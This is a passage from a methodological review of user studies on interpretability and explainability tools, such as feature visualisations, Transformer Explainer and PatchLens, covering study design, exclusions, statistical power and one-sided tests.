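This matters because the final distance combines the tool's limits with the user's error. Suppose the closest picture GANSlider can make is 6 units from the target, and a participant stops 8 units short of that picture. The two errors are at right angles, so the total is √(6² + 8²) = 10. If the closest picture in the chosen LatentGandr neighbourhood is 3 units from the target, a total of 10 means the participant stopped √(10² − 3²) = 9.5 units short of it. The two tools would then have equal scores, even though LatentGandr can get closer to the target and is harder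 to steer.

### The claim that LatentGandr outperforms GANSlider

Li and colleagues conclude that LatentGandr outperforms methods such as GANSlider, mainly on the basis of tests without users. In one test, they measured how much of each picture's code was lost when they described the code with only a few directions. Using six of LatentGandr's local directions lost less than using eight of GANSlider's global ones.

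That is a real advantage, but part of it follows from the method. Principal component analysis finds the directions that minimise the average squared error for its data, so directions fitted to one neighbourhood cannot do worse there, on average, than the same number fitted to the whole collection. The test also concerns existing pictures, so it doesn't show that users choose better ones or that they are less likely, as the researchers suggest, to wander into codes that produce unrealistic images.

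The user study found only that students got roughly as close to the target with both tools and took longer with LatentGandr, and that many liked its overview for getting started. The researchers say that LatentGandr reduces cognitive load, but they report no workload scores and acknowledge that searching for the right neighbourhood can become tedious.

The study also cannot show whether local directions help users, because LatentGandr also replaces sliders with grids and adds a map. The researchers built a version of LatentGandr with filmstrip sliders, which would make a better comparison. If both tools used filmstrips and started from the same picture, only the directions would differ.

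The task itself may favour sliders, which LatentGandr's two lead authors consider particularly effective for people who know what they want. Their later tool, *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is intended mainly for people who do not yet know. They tested it through demonstrations and a 40-minute walkthrough with one engineering expert, without any targets to rebuild. A walkthrough with one person cannot establish that a tool is better than its rivals, but a target picture tells participants exactly what to make, so rebuilding one does not show how well a tool helps people discover an idea.

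## Feature visualisations tested by forced choice

In 2020 and 2021, a research group in Tübingen used forced-choice tasks to test feature visualisations, which are synthetic images meant to show what a single unit of an image-recognition network responds to. In a forced-choice task, people pick one of two answers within seconds, so researchers can ask each person dozens of questions and use software to mark the answers. By comparison, participants in the LatentGandr study took about two minutes to rebuild a single picture.

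To make a feature visualisation, software starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation, the number that the unit outputs. The simplest version produces noisy images, so developers add constraints that make the images look more natural but may also make them less faithful to the network.

People can instead be shown real photographs that strongly activate the unit, which take less work to obtain. Supporters of feature visualisation think photographs can mislead. Dogs' eyes usually appear with the rest of the face, so photographs may not show which of the two the unit responds to. A synthetic image could in principle show only the eye.

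### From the laboratory to the web

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared natural images with feature visualisations in a within-subject experiment. Ten people familiar with convolutional neural networks (CNNs) answered questions about 45 units. For each unit, they saw nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

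Every participant did the task with feature visualisations, with reference photographs and with no reference images. The researchers varied whether feature visualisations or photographs came first, and used different test photographs for the same unit in each condition so that nobody could reuse an answer. They chose a within-subject design because it needed fewer participants. Participants were right 92 ± 2% of the time with reference photographs and 82 ± 4% with feature visualisations (± two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

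But a participant could match one dog photograph to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the eye or the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore set a task that should have suited feature visualisations better. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are still visible.

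This time the 323 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the main analysis used 50 people in each of five conditions. Four groups each saw nine reference images: feature visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

Each person answered 18 scored questions, one for each of 18 units from different parts of the network. The type of reference image and the set of test photographs varied between people. Five people in each condition answered each of the ten sets. The researchers randomised the order of the questions but used the same orders in every condition, so no group had an easier set or a better sequence.

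### Checks on people nobody is watching

The researchers mixed three catch trials, which had obvious answers, into the 18 scored questions. The paper's appendix lists five requirements for including someone's data:

- pass a practice block with every answer right, within five attempts
- answer at least two of the three catch trials correctly
- choose each side of the screen at least once
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions
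- take between 90 seconds and 15 minutes in total

The group without reference images had shorter minimum times and did not have to pass the practice block, because its practice questions had no obvious right answer. These differences make the comparison with that group slightly unfair. The practice requirement may have removed some careless or confused participants from the other four groups, which would make reference images look more useful than they are.

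The two lead researchers answered every question in every condition, and they too did better with reference images. However, they always started without the reference images and saw the same test pictures again in each later condition, so some of their improvement could come from practice.

### Why each person saw one type of image

Zimmermann and colleagues chose a between-subject design so that other researchers could test a new kind of visualisation on a new group without repeating the whole experiment. But people recruited years later may differ from the original groups, and random assignment cannot correct for that, so researchers who add a condition should also rerun at least one of the old ones.

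The between-subject design probably reduced precision less than it would have in a study of ratings. If someone has a 67% chance of answering each of 18 questions correctly, luck alone gives their score a standard deviation of √(0.67 × 0.33/18), or about 11 percentage points. Averaged over 50 people, this produces a range of about ±3 points, and Zimmermann and colleagues report ranges of ±3 or ±4. Most of the uncertainty therefore seems to come from luck on individual questions, and little from differences in people's ability. A within-subject design would have removed only the uncertainty due to those differences. It would also have produced more answers from each person, but so would asking each person more questions about one type of image.

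Short questions also make it easier to control for order. Sharma and Rawassizadeh had only seven tools to shuffle for each participant, and each tool took at least five minutes. A participant in the forced-choice experiment answered 21 questions in about seven minutes, including instructions and practice. The software could randomise the order of the questions and the side on which the right answer appeared.

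### A small gain over no images at all

| Reference images | Online participants correct | Two researchers correct | Seconds per answer, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 |
| Mixture | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 |
| Partly blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 68 ± 4%. People got 60% right with no information about the unit (last row), so the feature visualisations added about 8 points. Comparing 68% with the 50% expected from guessing would overstate the gain as 18 points.

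People can beat chance without reference images because networks tend to respond to the main object in a photograph. The researchers tested this by always choosing the copy whose patch left the main object more visible, and were right 63% of the time. Always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer part of the picture worked equally well.

Comparing an aid with no tool shows whether it helps at all, and comparing it with a simpler alternative, such as ordinary photographs, shows whether it is worth making. Feature visualisations helped, since every group with reference images did significantly better than the group without them, but they showed no advantage over photographs. The experiment could still have missed a modest difference between the aids. Combining the ranges for feature visualisations and photographs gives a difference of 0 ± 5 points, which is wide given that the aids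 added only 6 to 8 points.

The question was also much narrower than what people use these images for. Participants saw nine fixed images and could not investigate further. With a full interface, a researcher could cover other parts of a picture, watch the activation change and look at related units. Feature visualisations might be more useful as part of such an interface, but this experiment could not have detected that. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a patch of fixed size and shape cannot always cover exactly the part of the picture that matters.

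### Looking for biases planted in a network

The final goal is usually to understand more than a single unit. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people without technical training find out what a whole network relies on. They planted biases in the network's training data so that there would be correct answers.

Their software, Two4Two, draws two kinds of animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs is moved inwards or outwards. The researchers also made colour and block shape differ on average between the two kinds, so that a network could use them as clues. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to its kind.

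A network does not always use a planted bias, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and checked the effect. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer for 41.7% of pictures, changing the colour did so for 7.1% and changing the block shape for 3.9%. Changing how far the animal bent, which is part of its posture, reversed 3.6% of answers, almost as many as shape, but shape shifted the answer in a fairly consistent direction and bending did not. Participants could only call an attribute relevant or irrelevant, so someone who called posture relevant was marked wrong for a defensible answer.

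In the main experiment, 240 people recruited online each used one of three aids. The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how strongly the network classified them as Peeky or Stretchy. The second showed counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the network's classification. The third showed automatically discovered concepts by highlighting regions of example pictures that corresponded to patterns in the network's activity.

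These are the percentages of correct answers among the 192 people whose data the researchers kept:

| Attribute | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
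| Overall | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Participants did no better overall with either explanation than with the grid. The difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (p = .441), and participants using concepts did worse than chance. Many of them expected a relevant attribute to always be highlighted in full.

Differences on single attributes are not visible in the overall score, though. People using counterfactuals were better at spotting the colour bias (p = .033) but more likely to wrongly blame the background, because the altered pictures also changed the background slightly. Someone checking a medical system for hidden biases might accept a few false alarms to miss fewer real biases. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these single-attribute comparisons, but they corrected them for multiple testing.

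The exclusions probably favoured counterfactuals and concepts over the grid. After the experiment, two researchers read the participants' written reasons and removed people who seemed to have seriously misunderstood the task. They removed 9 of the 80 people who used the grid, 18 of the 80 who used counterfactuals and 21 of the 80 who used concepts. Some of those people may have understood the task but given confused answers because the explanation was confusing. With everyone included, counterfactuals might have done no better than the grid.

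A within-subject version would have needed a different network for each aid, because someone who had found the colour bias with one aid would already know the answer when using the next. The researchers first ran a smaller within-subject study, but it compared attributes rather than aids. All 50 participants used the grid, and of the 43 whose data they kept, 86% judged the legs correctly but only 49% the colour. This showed that the task was hard enough for a better aid to make a difference, which is worth checking before paying for a larger experiment.

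### More units and harder questions

The Tübingen experiments had all used one network, GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) returned to the easier choice between two whole photographs and collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. People got about 80% right when the references were photographs, whichever network the units came from. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and photographs again helped more than feature visualisations.

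Accuracy depended heavily on the test photographs. The main experiment used the photographs that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs with two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. The 82% and 92% from the first laboratory experiment therefore come from the easiest possible questions. A tool that helps people recognise the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may not help them predict its response to an ordinary one.

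Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also calculated how many units they needed to test, since units differ a lot in how easy they are to understand. They chose 84 per network, with 30 people answering about each. The 2021 experiment had covered only 18 units, and recruiting more people would not have made those units more typical of the network.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object to the forced choice because people can answer correctly by elimination. They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs that gave almost no information about the unit. People still got 60.0% right for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 had scored higher, 83% to 80%, but it exceeded this baseline by 23 points, compared with about 27 for ViT-B/32.

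This is a good reason to measure a baseline for every network or tool in a comparison. The reversed ranking is less certain, because the uncertainty in the two baselines alone is about ±3 points. It is also debatable whether elimination is cheating, since knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it.

Instead of a forced choice, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new picture that activates a feature and to describe the feature in words. They also replaced single units with features found by a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses the first one's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection, in the hope that each pattern stands for one thing. People felt most confident describing features from DINOv2, but it ranked last of six networks in the clicking task and second to last for how well the descriptions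 fitted the pictures.

Richer tasks take longer. For *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues asked 21 people to study example pictures, describe what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to, and predict how strongly it would respond to each of 16 patches in ten more pictures. They tested only two features, one for branches and one for water, because even these took people 25 minutes on average.

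The researchers kept answers from 16 people, who each made up to 320 predictions, so the results show in detail how well people understood those two features. But the autoencoder had 12,288 features, and the researchers had picked two that were among the most active. The 2021 participants gave only one answer about each unit but covered 18 units in about a quarter of the time.

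## Transformer Explainer: a within-subject study followed by a between-subject one

The Tübingen researchers showed each person only one type of image, partly so that other researchers could test new types later. Transformer Explainer had a stronger reason for using separate groups, because people who have learned how a network works from one tool still know it when they try the next.

A transformer is the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses. Transformer Explainer runs a small one, GPT-2, in the user's browser and draws the path that text takes through it. Users can type their own text, watch the model predict the next token, and change settings such as the temperature, which makes the choice of token more or less random. Cho, Kim and colleagues describe the tool in two papers, both called *Transformer Explainer*. At the time of the first (2025), the tool had 125,000 users, but the team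 had not yet run the user studies they were planning. The second, longer paper (2026) reports two user studies.

### A preference for the tool over a blog post

In the first study, 145 people used both Transformer Explainer and a static blog post, and 74% preferred the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 81%, so chance in who took part is unlikely to explain the majority. Participants also rated the tool significantly higher on most usability questions, including how much they enjoyed it and whether they would recommend it. They were less positive about how easy it was to use and understand, and some didn't know what to look at first.

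A within-subject design suits this question because people can only compare things they have tried. But the paper describes the study in a few sentences and does not report the order of the two resources, the time people spent on each or how the researchers recruited participants. Order could matter because someone who starts with the tool has to learn the subject and the interface together, without already knowing from the blog post what a token is.

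The preference is also less impressive than it looks. Participants favoured the tool by at least 2.8 to 1, but the men in Bangalore favoured an interviewer's phone over an identical one by 2.5 to 1. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a live model and a static page differ in obvious ways. But a static page is easy to beat on enjoyment, and Transformer Explainer ranked only fourth of seven interactive tools on SUS in the NeuroViz study.

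### The tool changed between the studies

After the first study, the researchers added guided lessons, which are 20 short pages of text that explain the network step by step, highlight the relevant part of the diagram and suggest things to try. The 74% therefore comes from a version of the tool without lessons, while the second study's quiz results come from a version with them.

Running the two studies in sequence was a sensible way to develop the tool, since the first revealed a problem and the second tested the version meant to fix it. But they do not show that people prefer the version that taught them more, and they cannot measure how much the lessons helped. Cho and colleagues report that complaints about where to start virtually disappeared and that participants rated the lessons as the most helpful feature. However, the second study also used different participants and a different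 procedure, which could also have affected the complaints.

The researchers could have tested the lessons' effect directly by giving some participants the new tool with the lessons switched off. They mainly credit interactivity for the tool's success, and 26 of its 30 users in the second study named interactivity as one of the most helpful aspects. Still, the lessons are largely text, so the tool could have done better than the blog post partly because its text was clearer.

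### Why learning carries over

Cho and colleagues used separate groups in the second study to minimise what they call knowledge transfer, where what people learn from one resource affects their quiz score after the next. Drug researchers have the same problem with treatments whose effects never wear off. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, give the example of a vaccine, which can permanently change recipients and so rule out a crossover trial.

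In an example with invented numbers, beginners answer 2 of 7 quiz questions correctly. Using the tool alone raises their score to 5, reading the blog post alone raises it to 4, and using both, in either order, raises it to 6.

| Order | Before | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, then blog post | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Blog post, then tool | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The tool's true advantage is one question. But people average 5.5 after using the tool and 5 after reading the blog post, so a within-subject study that compared these scores would show an advantage of only half a question.

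### Remedies and what they cost

Testing people before and after each resource lets researchers compare gains instead of scores. In the example, the average gain is 2.5 questions from the tool and 1.5 from the blog post, which gives the correct difference of 1, but only because both orders end at the same score. If the blog post made the tool easier to follow, so that people who read the post first finished with a score of 7, the difference in gains would be 1.5.

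Comparing gains also saves fewer participants than researchers might hope. When everyone finishes at about the same level, the second gain mostly reflects what participants had not learned from the first resource. The comparison then depends largely on that first resource, which differed between participants. The researchers also need three equally difficult quizzes, and the first one shows participants what to look for. *The Problem of Carryover Effects (1 of 2)* describes an extreme case, a surprise memory test, which works only once because participants expect it the second time.

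Another remedy is to teach a different topic with each method. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared lectures with active classes, in which students tried to solve problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. Half of their 149 physics students had an active class on static equilibrium and then a lecture on fluids. The other half studied the same topics in the same order, but with the methods swapped. Knowing more about static equilibrium should not help much with a test on fluids.

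This approach keeps much of the precision of a within-subject design. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) taught students about high blood pressure one day and how to read heart traces the next. They calculated that 142 students would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, whereas a study with two separate groups would need about 390 students in each.

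This design requires a second set of materials, a second quiz and two topics that do not depend on each other. Transformer Explainer covers only one kind of network, so the researchers would have to split that subject in two, and most of it doesn't split easily. Attention, the step in which the network combines information from different tokens, makes little sense to someone who hasn't learned how the network represents a token as numbers. The temperature setting could be a separate topic, but a comparison using such small topics would not show how well a tool explains the whole network.

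The simplest remedy is to analyse only each person's results from the first resource they tried. However, a sample sized for a crossover trial will then probably be too small, as *Fatigue may improve equally after balance and endurance training in multiple sclerosis* points out.

The first Transformer Explainer study had enough participants to measure both learning and preference. A quiz after the first resource would have compared about 72 people with 72 others, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.5 standard deviations. With 30 people per group, as in the second study, the difference would have to be over 0.7 for the same chance of detection. After the quiz, participants could have tried the other resource and said which they preferred. The sessions would have been longer, and the quiz might have changed how people used the second resource.

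### The second study

Cho and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants had to be interested in how text-generating AI works but know little about it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to Transformer Explainer, to Jay Alammar's illustrated blog post on GPT-2, or to videos from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown.

Three instructors helped set six learning objectives: how the model generates text, its overall structure, how it turns text into numbers, attention, the layers that follow attention, and how it chooses the next token. The researchers cut unrelated material from the blog post and videos so that each resource would take about 30 minutes. Participants could study for up to 45 minutes. They then took a closed-book multiple-choice quiz with two questions on attention and one on each of the other objectives.

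All three groups answered the same questions, which covered only ideas found in all three resources. The quiz may still have favoured the tool, because its guided lessons cover the main topics in almost the same order as the objectives, and two of the three instructors co-wrote the paper. Deslauriers and colleagues took more care to avoid this by having someone write their tests from a list of objectives without seeing the teaching materials.

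Participants took no quiz beforehand. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but one group of 30 could still have started with more knowledge than another by chance. The researchers adjusted for participants' ratings of their own mathematical ability and familiarity with AI, but neither reliably predicted quiz scores. A short pre-test would probably have measured prior knowledge better.

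The paper also doesn't report how long each group studied. If the tool held people's attention for longer, they may have learned more only because they spent more time studying. That would be an advantage for someone learning at home, but it would not show that people learn more per minute with the tool.

### Checks that removed 38 people

The researchers kept 90 of the 128 people who started. Participants had to answer at least two of three easy questions about their own resource, such as the range of the tool's temperature slider. The researchers also excluded people who spent 7.1 seconds or less per quiz question, or five minutes or less actively using their resource.

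Online studies need checks like these, but people were excluded after random assignment, and the questions about the resources differed between groups. The paper does not report how many people were excluded from each group. The totals are consistent with about 13 exclusions per group, but also with excluding 20 of 50 tool users and 9 of 39 people in each of the other groups. In the second case, the tool's average would come from a more heavily screened group. Reporting the exclusions by group and repeating the analysis with everyone who took the quiz would show whether the exclusions affected the comparison.

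### The quiz results and a one-sided test

Tool users got 73.3% of the answers right, or 154 out of 210. The researchers compared the groups using a mixed model, which predicts the chance p that a person gets a question right:

log(p/(1 − p)) = group + maths rating + AI familiarity + person

The last term accounts for some people being better at the quiz than others. Without it, the model would treat the 210 answers as if they came from 210 different people, and the results would look too precise. If the correlation between two answers from the same person were 0.2, for example, the true standard error would be about 1.5 times the one calculated without this term.

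The tool's users did better than the blog readers and the video viewers (p = .021 for each comparison). These were planned one-sided tests, which could detect only an advantage for the tool. A one-sided test gives half the p-value of a two-sided test when the result goes in the expected direction. Using one is hard to justify here, because anyone choosing teaching materials would also want to know if the tool taught people less than a blog post.

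The researchers used the Holm correction for the two comparisons, which doubles the smaller p-value and leaves the larger one unchanged unless it is now the lower of the two. If the published figures include this correction, two-sided tests would give p = .042 for both comparisons, and the tool's advantage would be barely significant. If the figures are uncorrected, the corrected two-sided value would be .084. The evidence that the tool teaches more is therefore moderate at best.

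The results for individual objectives are weaker. The tool's users did better than video viewers on the network's overall structure (p = .026) and better than blog readers on how it chooses the next token (p = .011). These p-values were corrected for the two comparison groups but not for the six objectives. Tool users did comparatively badly on the layers after attention, the only objective without its own interactive features. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction helps people learn, but the question about those layers may have been harder.

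### Feeling informed after a video

Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog readers'. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted not remembering the details in the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand something without helping them recall it.

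Deslauriers and colleagues found a clearer gap. Students in active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than students in lectures, but their ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower. The researchers think students mistook the extra effort for a sign that they were learning less. However, when Boedeker and colleagues made a similar comparison, students in the interactive sessions both scored higher (by 0.27 standard deviations) and felt they had learned more (by 0.56).

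The gap between felt and tested understanding in the video group is less certain, because the researchers did not test whether it was larger than the gap among tool users. Quiz scores differed significantly between the groups and ratings did not, but with 30 people per group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in the ratings.

Video viewers also had nothing to compare the video with. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, points out that between-subject studies have context effects too, because receiving only one treatment is itself a context. But trying both methods does not necessarily make people better judges. The physics students who attended the lecture before their active class still underrated what they learned.

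### When one tool already takes an hour

Session length can also rule out a within-subject design. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested DeepSeer, a tool for finding faults in recurrent neural networks, which read text one piece at a time. DeepSeer groups the network's internal states into a diagram and shows which words lead to each one. The researchers compared it with LIME, a popular tool that highlights the words that most influenced a prediction.

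Each of the 28 graduate students joined a video call, watched a five-minute tutorial and practised for five minutes. They then had 30 minutes to explore a network and describe its behaviour, and ten minutes to explain five of its mistakes. The session took about an hour. Wang and colleagues decided that a two-hour session would leave people too tired and frustrated, so each student used only one tool. The NeuroViz participants, who had no questions to answer, tried seven tools in less than 50 minutes.

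Holding the two sessions on different days would have reduced the fatigue. The medical students' sessions were on different days as part of a course, but volunteers might not come back for a second call. Knowledge of one network's faults would not have been a serious obstacle either, because the researchers had trained two networks. Each student could have used a different network with each tool, as participants in the ExCritique study used a different dataset with each tool.

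Students using DeepSeer gave reasonable explanations for an average of 4.3 of the five mistakes, compared with 1.9 for those using LIME (p < .0001). With 14 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, and it detected this one because it was so large.

Part of the difference may come from how the answers were marked. Two of the researchers worked out the correct explanations by inspecting the network's internal states and its training data. DeepSeer displays a summary of those states and LIME does not, so students using DeepSeer had much the same evidence as the markers.

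## PatchLens: strangers recruited online and an inconclusive result

After Transformer Explainer outperformed a blog post and videos in Cho and colleagues' quiz, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues used it as the baseline for their own tool, PatchLens, in a November 2026 paper of the same name. Their 61 participants had no formal background in AI, joined through Prolific and worked alone in their browsers.

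PatchLens offers two techniques that researchers use to study language models. Logit lens shows which tokens the model's internal state is closest to at each layer, so a person can see how a prediction develops. Activation patching copies an internal state from one prompt's run into another's, to test whether the output depends on it. For example, a model with 70 billion weights completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If a user drags the right state over from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris".

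Each person used only one tool, so no one could carry knowledge from one tool to another. They answered a survey, worked with the tool, and then completed ratings and a quiz. The median time was 54 minutes, and each person received $12.

### A gap of 1.22 questions

The quiz had 13 multiple-choice questions on how language models produce text. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 right answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34). The interval includes both zero and a Transformer Explainer lead of more than two and a half questions, so the study does not establish whether Transformer Explainer taught people more or the tools are equally good. A PatchLens lead of more than about a third of a question is unlikely.

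Lincroft and colleagues also report a minimum detectable effect of 2.20 questions. This is the smallest true difference that a study has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. The interval extends 1.56 questions either side of the observed difference, or about two standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.78. An observed difference must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of samples to pass that point. The minimum detectable effect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.78, or about 2.2 questions.

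If the true difference was one question, this study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 300 people, nearly five (2.2²) times as many. An observed difference of 1.8 questions would have been significant here, even though it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect of 2.20.

Showing that two tools are equivalent requires a different test. Researchers decide how large a difference they would ignore, say one question either way, and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. Here the interval runs from about −2.5 to 0.1, so the result does not show equivalence. Even if the averages had been identical, the interval would have run from −1.3 to 1.3, so a study of this size could not have shown equivalence to within one question. Lincroft and colleagues claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

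A more reliable quiz would have helped only a little. The quiz's reliability was 0.756, so about a quarter of the variation in scores was measurement noise and the rest came from real differences between people. Removing all the noise would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 1.9 questions. A pre-test that correlated 0.6 with the final quiz would lower it to about 1.8, because the researchers could adjust for what people already knew. They left out a pre-test to save time and to avoid showing people the material in advance.

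### A question in one tool's vocabulary

One question is about what changes inside a model when a user puts three labelled film reviews in a prompt before asking about a new one. The right answer is that the model takes the examples as part of its input and "its weights are not changed". Two of the three wrong answers also mention weights. The word appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial, so a PatchLens user could understand the idea and still not recognise the answer.

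Without this question, the difference is −0.91 out of 12, so one question accounts for a quarter of the gap. The change of 0.31 also means the share of people who answered it correctly was about 31 percentage points higher with Transformer Explainer. Lincroft and colleagues found the problem in a review after the study and kept the question in their main analysis. They were right to keep it, because researchers who drop questions afterwards can influence the result. Checking every question against the text of both tools before recruiting anyone would have avoided the problem.

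The quiz may have favoured PatchLens in other ways, since the researchers wrote it alongside the PatchLens tutorial. However, it covered only what both tools could teach, so it left out logit lens and activation patching. PatchLens users would probably have predicted the effect of a patch better, but Transformer Explainer users had no chance to learn that.

### Six people who change the result

The researchers started with 70 submissions that they had approved for payment. Three people had not finished the final survey, which left 67. The researchers then excluded six more:

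- four had submitted the first survey repeatedly, changing what they said about their AI background until they passed the screener
- one had received both tool assignments
- one had finished the final survey, including the quiz, in under five minutes

Four of the six used PatchLens and two used Transformer Explainer. Putting all six back into the analysis shrinks the difference from −1.22 to −0.54 (interval −2.08 to 0.99). To produce that change, the four PatchLens users must have averaged at least 8.5 right answers, well above the rest of their group. If the other two scored at chance, the four must have averaged over 10. Three of the four had changed their answers to the screener, and people who hide a background in AI probably know more about it than most.

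Excluding them was reasonable, because the study was about non-experts and they had broken the rules before using either tool, so neither tool can have caused it. Excluding the person who rushed the final survey is harder to justify, because a frustrating tool might make someone rush. But six of the 67 people can more than halve the gap between the tools, so the gap is a poor basis for ranking them.

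People who passed the screener could earn $12, while those who failed got $0.14. Anyone who lied on the first attempt would have passed unnoticed. Researchers can make lying harder by counting only the first attempt and by mixing the important question with others so that people cannot tell which answer leads to the paid session.

### What participants chose to do

Logs can show differences that a quiz misses. Lincroft and colleagues counted the prompts that participants ran beyond each tool's own examples. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users ran 211 prompts of their own in total. Transformer Explainer users ran 27, and all but one of those just added words to the tool's default sentence.

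One PatchLens lesson shows that the model has access only to the prompt, using a sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier. One participant wrote a similar prompt about pets, and also asked the model for their own mother's name. These prompts are better evidence of engagement than a rating, but they do not show that the participant drew the right conclusion.

Part of the difference comes from how the tools work. Transformer Explainer displays a finished example as soon as it opens, and nine of its users never ran a prompt. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest that users try their own. Adding the same suggestion to Transformer Explainer would show how much of the difference comes from the suggestion. There is also no sign that writing prompts raised quiz scores, since the group that wrote more of them scored lower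 on average.

PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8 for Transformer Explainer users (p = .009). Ten PatchLens users and two Transformer Explainer users gave ratings below 7. The effect size, Cliff's δ, was −0.38. If every PatchLens user is paired with every Transformer Explainer user, δ is the share of pairs in which the PatchLens user gave the higher rating minus the share in which that user gave the lower one.

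This result would remain significant after correcting for the four ratings compared, and the other three ratings did not differ reliably. But the low demand is hard to interpret because quiz scores were no higher. PatchLens may have explained things more clearly, or its tutorial may have required less effort. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), although they got fewer answers right.

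### Sessions with and without a moderator

In an unmoderated session, researchers learn only what the software records and what participants write. One PatchLens user spent a long time on activation patching and wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". They may have dragged the wrong cell, or the patch may have worked but left the answer unchanged. A moderator on a video call would have seen which happened and could have asked what the person expected.

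Supervised sessions are good for finding problems early. The PatchLens team held two workshops with philosophy graduate students before recruiting online. In the first, students were confused that the model predicts a next token at every position, not only at the end, and the team later added an explanation to the tool. In the second, two students lost confidence in PatchLens because a stray space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output, which the team fixed before the main study.

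Participants can think aloud with a moderator present or record themselves without one. Hertzum, Borlund and Kristoffersen studied both kinds of session in *What do thinking-aloud participants say?* Participants often described their experience of the software, and these comments were mostly relevant to finding usability problems. Explanations and ideas for redesign were also mostly relevant, but participants rarely offered them, though a moderator can ask for them.

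A moderator can also keep time, sort out misunderstandings and notice if someone opens another tab to look up an answer. But participants may favour a tool they think is the moderator's, as the men in Bangalore did, and they have less reason to be polite about a tool when they work alone.

Unmoderated studies can be much larger. The NeuroViz, ExCritique, ReTrace and DeepSeer studies used video calls and each had 16 to 31 participants. The GANSlider study had 138, and the online test of feature visualisations had 323. Paying 70 people $12 each costs $840 before Prolific's fees, while moderating 70 sessions of 54 minutes would take a researcher over 60 hours, plus the time to arrange them.

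Participants' equipment matters more in an unmoderated study because nobody is there to help. Moderated sessions can test a prototype at any stage of development, but unmoderated ones need web-based software, according to UXPA Magazine's *A Moderated Debate*. PatchLens and Transformer Explainer both run in a browser. Transformer Explainer runs its small model on the participant's own computer, so an old laptop could slow it down. PatchLens relies on a remote server and a working connection, and it fits only 8 to 12 layers on the screen, depending on window size. Software for an unmoderated study should therefore record window size, loading times and errors.

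### Five of ten participants kept

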